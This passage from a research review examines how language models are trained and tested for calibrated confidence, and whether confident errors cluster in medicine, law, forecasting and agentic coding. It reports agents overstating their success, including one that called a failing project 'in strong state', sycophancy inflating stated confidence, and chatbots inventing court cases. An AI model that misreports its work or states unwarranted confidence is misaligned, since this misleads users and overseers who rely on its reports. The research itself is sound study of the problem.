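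To fix this, they split the reward, scoring the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness and the confidence tokens only on calibration. Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.13 with the split, compared with 57.3% and 0.26 without it. Zhang and colleagues separated correctness and calibration in a similar way by replacing the confidence target in distillation, and they also lost almost no accuracy. Lee and Lee kept a single reward but added a penalty based on the model's confidence in its reasoning. This recovered most of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-7B had lost but little of Qwen3-8B's much smaller loss, and Llama-8B remained 2.8 points less accurate than with correctness-only training.

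Rewarding confidence separately from correctness protects accuracy but doesn't always make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues took a model that had finished correctness-only training and then rewarded only its discussion of doubts and its stated confidence. It was 62.0% accurate on HotpotQA with an ECE of 0.08, but it had mostly learned to state lower confidence, and its AUROC was just 0.53, barely above chance.

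### Rewarding "I don't know"

Abstention rewards change a model's willingness to answer. The usual scheme trains the model with the penalty for wrong answers described earlier and gives "I don't know" a score of zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 point for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which means the model should answer only if it is at least 50% confident in the first case and 99% in the second. The training data needs only questions with checkable answers, including some the model can't answer correctly.

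*TruthRL* (2025) reports that the ordinary reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while a three-way reward preserved it. But training can also make a model abstain too often, according to *KARL* (2026). GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", so abstaining always scores higher in those groups. *KARL* also reports that learning stops once every attempt in a group earns the same reward.

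*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls how much accuracy a model gives up to hallucinate less. Newer methods adjust that reward for each question according to how often the model's attempts at it succeed. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to beat a fixed reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets without losing accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer from retrieved documents.

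A model trained with a single-threshold reward learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of this kind that gave half a point for declining to answer. The model's accuracy matched RLCR's, but when they asked it to state its confidence in every answer, its expected calibration error was 0.31.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, which might avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues trained a model this way, varying the threshold $t$ from question to question and setting the penalty to match. In their early experiments, the model declined too often even when errors carried no penalty, and its refusals hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer method for directly training the same choice between answering and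 declining.

Wu and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence $q$ and averaged the reward over all thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining $2t-1$, so that answering pays when the chance of being right is above $t$. If the model answers whenever $q$ is above $t$, and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward is

$$\int_0^q(2y-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2yq-q^2=y-(q-y)^2.$$

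This is RLCR's reward. Rewarding calibrated confidence therefore means rewarding good decisions at every threshold, and whoever uses the model can choose the threshold later.

### Training on the model's own success rate

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that the model states the number $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward, then training pushes that number up in proportion to

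$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, but states 95% confidence on 99 occasions out of 100 and 40% on the other, the push towards stating 40% is about 0.003. If it stated each number half the time, the push would be 25 times as strong.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was less than 10% lower. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and got an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for correctness-only training, so RLCR does not always have this problem.

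Wang and colleagues address this with a round of supervised training beforehand. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right responses and 30% for the wrong ones. The average target is still 60%, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. It learns confidence from all the responses but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones. Across 16 tests and five kinds of reinforcement learning, this improved both calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed similar. The method requires many marked attempts, but no human has to judge how confident the model should be.

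### Adjusting confidence afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its numbers. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides the log-odds of every confidence by a constant $T$:

$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $T=3$, a confidence of 99% becomes 82% and one of 95% becomes 73%. Choosing $T$ requires a modest set of marked answers. The method changes neither the answers nor their order by confidence, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. It can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, and it leaves 100% at 100%, which is a limitation for models that state 100% most of the time.

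A separate classifier can also improve discrimination, because it evaluates the question and answer afresh. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for plain RLCR. This didn't reduce accuracy, but it requires running a second large model. On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier did worse than RLCR. Ma and colleagues' classifier, a small network that saw only token statistics, had an AUROC of only 0.58 even on mathematics.

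### New subjects, open questions and users

RLCR's calibration partly carries over to new subjects, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still poor. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions their model could give several contradictory answers high confidences that added up to more than 100%.

Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model trained only on mathematics acquired a transferable "meta-skill". Its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70 after training, so it had become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in a subject it never practiced. But it was right only 5.8% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.34, where lower is better. Stating 5.8% confidence every time would have scored 0.05. GPT-5 scored 0.18 on the same questions, which did beat its own constant-confidence score of 0.25. Some discrimination transferred to the small model,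 but its stated confidence was still far too high.

All these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. Wu and colleagues had a model rate each step of a solution and trained on the lowest rating, so that only the final answer needed marking. An essay or a piece of advice may have no final answer to mark. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues both suggest using agreement among repeated answers instead, but that would teach a model to be confident in the errors it repeats. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a match between agreement and correctness. It found that this reward alone can leave accuracy stagnant or falling, and that it has to be combined with a reward for right answers.

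Chatbots also learn from people's preferences, but none of the experiments above included a reward for pleasing users. Suppose users' preference for confident replies adds a bonus of $bq$ to RLCR's reward. The confidence that maximizes expected reward is then $p+b/2$, so a bonus of 0.2 would make the model overstate its chances by 10 points even if everything else worked perfectly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* proposes adding a calibration penalty to preference training. Its penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which favors exaggeration, as the earlier comparison with the Brier score showed. A squared penalty would be safer, but how large it must be depends on how strongly users prefer confidence, which these experiments don't measure.

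Calibration does not automatically improve with capability, since training only for correctness can raise accuracy by 23 points without improving discrimination. Calibration needs its own training target, and methods that kept this target separate from the one for correctness lost little or no accuracy. Training calibration also requires a large supply of questions with known answers. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, though Zhang and colleagues tested their method on models of up to 32 billion. The low hallucination rate of Gemini 4 shows that a leading model can become more cautious, but not that its confidence is accurate.

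## Are confident errors concentrated where mistakes cost most?

A model can be well calibrated on average and badly overconfident on the questions that matter most. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. It gets 92.1% of 950 routine questions right, but only 50% of 50 high-stakes ones. That makes 900 right answers in all, so its overall calibration is perfect. If a high-stakes error costs 100 times as much as a routine one, the 50 high-stakes questions still account for almost all of the loss:

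$$\frac{25\times 100}{25\times 100+75\times 1}=\frac{2{,}500}{2{,}575}\approx 97\%.$$

Calibration scores for the full set can't reveal the problem, because every answer has the same confidence. A tester who scored the high-stakes questions separately would find the model overconfident by 40 points on them and underconfident by about 2 points on the rest.

The 97% figure proves little by itself, because high-stakes errors can account for most of the loss even when the model is not overconfident. If the model were right on 90% of the questions in both groups, its confidence would be accurate in each, but the high-stakes questions would still account for 84% of the loss (5 errors with a loss of 100 each, against 95 with a loss of 1 each). To show that confident errors are concentrated on high-stakes questions, a study has to find a larger overconfidence gap on those questions than on low-stakes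 ones.

### Why costly errors might be confident ones

High-stakes questions may just be harder. Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and they can't work out an arbitrary fact that their training data barely mentions. A question about a rare disease or an obscure legal precedent is likely to be both hard and barely covered in the training data. If difficulty fully explains the confident errors on high-stakes questions, an equally obscure question about postage stamps should produce just as much overconfidence. Some high-stakes questions are also easy, such as those about the symptoms of a stroke, which many texts describe.

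Averaging across subjects can hide a concentration of confident errors where mistakes do the most harm. The headline hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, for example, combine results from questions on law and health with results from questions on the humanities.

Users might also check less as models improve. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and its users catch half of the errors, so 5 answers mislead someone. If the model improves to 5 wrong answers but its users stop checking, 5 still mislead someone. There is little evidence that users do check less. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people acted on AI medical advice whatever its quality. The 2024 *Nature* study discussed earlier found that people often missed errors on hard questions. Both suggest that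 people check poorly, but neither shows that they check less when the model is better.

Finally, an error usually does harm only if someone believes it, and a confident answer is easier to believe. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half stated with confidence and half with a warning. If users act on 80% of the confident errors and 20% of the others, 40 confident errors and 10 hedged ones do harm. Confident errors then make up half of all errors but 80% of the harmful ones. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) calls wrong medical advice given with high certainty a "confident failure". Confident errors will be overrepresented in any list of serious incidents, even if the model is no more overconfident on high-stakes questions than on low-stakes ones.

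### Medical questions

In 2025, Griot and colleagues argued that language models lack the self-knowledge that reliable medical reasoning requires. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes questions whose correct option is missing and questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports on two OpenAI models that answered the 1,373 MetaMedQA questions and stated their confidence in each answer.

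| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Noticed that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Noticed that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The overconfidence gap fell from 23 points for GPT-4.1-nano to 6 for GPT-5.5. Higher accuracy explains part of the drop, but AUROC also rose, so GPT-5.5's confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.5 has an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so medicine is not obviously a particular weakness, though multiple-choice exam questions are easier than recalling facts unaided. Its wrong answers still came with high average confidence, and it missed nearly half of the unanswerable questions. Because GPT-4.1-nano is both very small and older, the comparison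 can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

Real patients don't arrive with a list of options that includes the right diagnosis. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with an option to decline. They tested 17 models on two sets of exam-style questions and on difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. When the real cases offered three wrong diagnoses and "None of the above", GPT-4o rejected all three diagnoses about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. When the last option was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", 20%. All three options let the model avoid a wrong diagnosis, so the difference comes from their wording.

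Guo and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as the rate at which it finds the right option minus the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. In several model families, this deficit grew with size. The deficit can grow even while both rates improve, because a tiny model that guesses at random scores the same on both and so has no deficit. GPT-5.2 rejected more wrong diagnoses than GPT-4o did. The bias also appears outside medicine. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model avoided "none of the above" on general questions.

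Difficulty did matter, since models rejected wrong options least often on the real cases. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average rejection rate by 8.5 points on one set of exam-style questions, 4.0 on the other and 2.4 on the real cases.

### Emergencies and test formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues came closer to testing whether errors are concentrated where they do the most harm, because they compared errors at different levels of urgency. In January 2026, they tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI had just launched. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the team ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's sex and whether a friend had called the symptoms harmless. Half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency.

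| Correct advice | Cases | Correct responses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% | 65% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 77% | 23% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

Accuracy was lowest at both ends of the scale, which Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute to a bias toward the middle. The tool overestimated the urgency for patients who could have stayed at home and underestimated it for those in danger.

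The 52% error rate comes from four cases of two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health described rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but concluded that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no such errors in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 emergency responses lowers the error rate to 17%. The result depends heavily on which emergencies the testers choose. It also fits the difficulty explanation, since the tool failed when the danger depended on how the illness was developing.

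The measured error rate also depends on the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on the same 60 cases, without the variations in patient details. On the four emergencies behind the 52%, 17% of responses to the original exam-style prompt gave advice that was not urgent enough. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. All the free-text errors recommended same-day care, which the graders had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to seek help sooner if a particular sign appeared, which a four-level scale cannot record.

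In a separate version of the asthma case, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write a normal reply. Two Claude models got every attempt right in both formats. The error rate for emergencies is therefore not stable enough to compare with the rate for routine cases, though these results don't prove that the tools are safe.

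There is some evidence of extra caution on medical questions. ChatGPT Health never told an emergency patient just to monitor symptoms at home, and in cases where two levels of urgency were reasonable, only 3 of its 480 responses fell below the safe minimum. But its safeguards were not reliably stronger when the risk was higher. A crisis helpline banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In one of these cases, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when normal laboratory results were added.

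Ramaswamy and colleagues' answer format included a confidence rating, but they report how errors varied with urgency, not how calibration did. Their findings are therefore evidence on whether errors are concentrated in emergencies, but not on whether overconfidence is.

### Citations in law, medicine, research and code

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares four professional fields within one test. The test has 950 opening questions, each followed by two more from a model that plays the user. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge model then finds the cited sources, reads them in full where it can, and checks whether they support the claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For code, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and scores each response as a whole rather than claim by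 claim, so those figures can't be compared with the others.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 47 | 87 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 |
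| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Larger and newer models made fewer unsupported claims in every field, which suggests that greater capability does not make high-stakes errors more common. Reasoning usually lowered the rate of unsupported claims, but more reasoning didn't always lower it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% regardless of effort.

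Web search cut Opus 4.5's error rate on medical questions by two thirds, but did not reduce GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions. Search was better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still did not support about half of its claims. A reader who only checks that a source exists would miss most of these errors.

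The rate of unsupported claims doesn't rise with the likely harm from a mistake. Medical questions produced about as many unsupported claims as questions about academic papers, and legal questions produced far fewer. However, all four fields in the test are classed as high-stakes, so it has no routine questions for comparison.

Fan and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with 350 short questions about arts, geography, history, research and science. They found no clear effect of subject. Rarity had a larger effect. Models often made up details about obscure but real artworks and papers, and were more likely to decline to answer when the item was fictitious. This supports the difficulty explanation, but the experiment didn't cover medicine or law. It also measured whether sources support claims, so it can't show how confident the models were.

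### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and litigants have repeatedly filed documents that cite court decisions invented by a chatbot. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of rulings that deal with such material, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer who had used ChatGPT cited ten fabricated cases.

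The list has grown fast. An early notice, beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, reported 121 cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 by December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The company Vaquill AI put the count at 2,184 as of October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

These numbers don't measure how often models invent cases. A ruling enters the list only if someone relied on the false material, someone else noticed, and a judge wrote about it. Charlotin says he does not track the wider universe of fake citations. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which analyzed the US lawyers in the list, warned that the data in its analysis went out of date almost immediately. The count would rise if models invented more cases, more lawyers used AI, or more judges checked. Nobody knows how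 many court filings contain AI-written passages, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

The list does illustrate selection. If a chatbot marks a case as unconfirmed, the lawyer is more likely to look it up and leave it out, so the errors that reach a judge are mostly those that looked reliable. The format of a false citation also suggests confidence, because it includes party names, a court and a date, as a real one does.

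To measure an error rate, someone has to choose the questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, even though these tools retrieve real documents before answering. Those figures are error rates, but they come without a comparison to questions where mistakes do less harm. Longer legal work is even harder to assess. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) notes that earlier legal tests examined only single replies, and none covered models that carry out several steps with tools.

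### Forecasts of runaway growth

The clearest evidence that capability can worsen a serious kind of error comes from forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied processes whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly turn, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. Up to 29 models, the most capable being Claude Opus 4.6, forecast each series by giving five quantiles. The highest, the 90th percentile, is the value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time.

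Many forecasting tests ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether cases will exceed 150, and give the answer a Brier score. Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less, and $y$ is the actual outcome,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\geq y]\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

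Suppose two models forecast the number of cases in an epidemic, and both give a 90% chance to 100 cases. One gives the remaining 10% to 200 cases and the other gives it to 10,000. The outcome is 100. Both models assigned a 10% chance to more than 150 cases, so both have a Brier score of 0.01 at that threshold. Their CRPS values are $0.1^2\times100=1$ and $0.1^2\times9{,}900=99$, because CRPS takes into account how far the upper tail extends, while the Brier score at a single threshold can't distinguish a slightly high tail from an absurd one.

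The table gives the rank correlation between models' general capability and the quality of their forecasts, as measured by CRPS. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Simulated strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemic | −0.62 |
| Steady growth followed by a similar crash | +0.61 |
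| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices from 2006, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza, recent US data | +0.14 |

More capable models are better at detecting accelerating growth, and they extend it further. In the strategy game and the measles data, this pushed their 90th percentile forecasts far above the eventual outcome, while their 10th percentile forecasts barely moved. Extending steady growth does little damage, because a straight line doesn't get steeper. On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The correlation was also positive when the researchers converted the models' quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. Selecting models only by the usual scores would therefore have meant choosing those with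 the worst upper-tail forecasts.

Model size and post-training both contributed to the error. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each as a base model and as a chatbot. Post-training raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases, along with the country and date, turned the correlation positive. Identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference, even though the models recognized the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

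Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth trend had already broken, so those results can't show how often such failures happen. The measles data avoid that problem because they cover all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962. In those data, a high upper tail improved forecasts in severe seasons but worsened them in mild seasons, which were more common. A health agency that relied on these forecasts would prepare for an epidemic that didn't come more often than it would miss a real one, and the study doesn't estimate the harm from either mistake. The influenza result also suggests that the shape of the growth, rather than the seriousness of the subject, causes the failure.

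### Agents that predict their own success

An AI agent that wrongly expects to succeed at a multi-step task can waste hours or leave behind work that nobody checks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared predicted with actual success on 100 difficult software repairs. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent built on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

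The estimates were also poor at separating good repairs from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates from agents that saw only the task and the existing code did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences could be due to chance. In one example, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair needed an exact name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent gave 82% after seeing a plausible-looking repair, which failed.

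When told to look for bugs, the reviewers gave 45% of failed repairs a confidence of 70% or higher, down from 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad repairs, so rescaling its original scores worked better. A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much either. Before any attempt, all three models made the same prediction about whether the repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

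Agents don't necessarily notice failure as they work. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident about repairs they would complete, which made their estimates more informative early on. Their confidence then gradually rose on repairs they would fail, which erased the advantage. GPT-4o, the weakest model in that experiment, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent on a machine-learning project that called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395.

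An AUROC above chance may still overstate how well an agent can predict whether its own attempt will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a pooled score also reflects the difficulty of the task and the number of steps already taken.

The repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' test were hard, with success rates of 22% to 35%, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict overconfidence. The test included no equally hard but less important tasks for comparison.

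### Raising the price of an error

Researchers can keep the task the same and change what a mistake costs, instead of comparing different subjects. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could complete half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

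After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed, and it made almost nothing. Sonnet was already somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks it could do. This ability did not improve, but Sonnet profited by declining more of the contracts where it rated its chances lower. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Their choices were roughly rational given those predictions, so their losses came from bad estimates rather than indifference to risk.

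In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when confidence is above 99%. The models still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

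Wang and colleagues then applied the penalty formula on the models' behalf, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to −0.004. All ten models improved but still did worse than if they had declined every question. Their stated confidence contained useful information that they hadn't acted on, but it was too high to rely on when errors were heavily penalized.

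Other models do respond to the stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B declined more often when its confidence was low and when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering. It gave its confidence too little weight, however. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment described earlier also declined more often as the penalty rose, though not often enough. The contract experiment gave models feedback on their failures and used equal gains and losses, which may be why their decisions looked more sensible than those in Wang and colleagues' test.

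If models don't become cautious enough when the stakes are higher, their errors will do the most harm where the stakes are highest, even if the models are equally overconfident everywhere. A hospital using such a model could reduce that harm by setting its own confidence threshold, if the model's confidence was accurate on the hospital's own cases.

### What a direct test would need

No study seems to have tested whether models are more overconfident on questions where mistakes have serious consequences than on equally difficult questions where they don't. Lists of incidents make confident errors look concentrated in high-stakes cases partly because serious errors are more likely to be listed. The forecasting results do show a serious error that grows with capability and that common scores don't detect, but only for one kind of forecast.

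A direct test could pair high-stakes and low-stakes questions about equally obscure facts, such as the maximum safe dose of a drug and the year it first went on sale. The model would state its confidence in each answer, and the tester would compare the overconfidence gaps for the two groups. Accuracy would need to be about equal in both groups, because otherwise the hard-easy effect could produce a difference.

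The test would also need many different questions. If a model states 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is nearly 6 points with 50 questions, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2 points. Repeating a few cases with small changes, as in the 64 responses to four emergencies, adds much less information, because a model that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others. The tester would also have to rate how serious a mistake on each question would be before seeing any answers, because rating them afterwards would bring back the selection bias that makes lists of incidents misleading.
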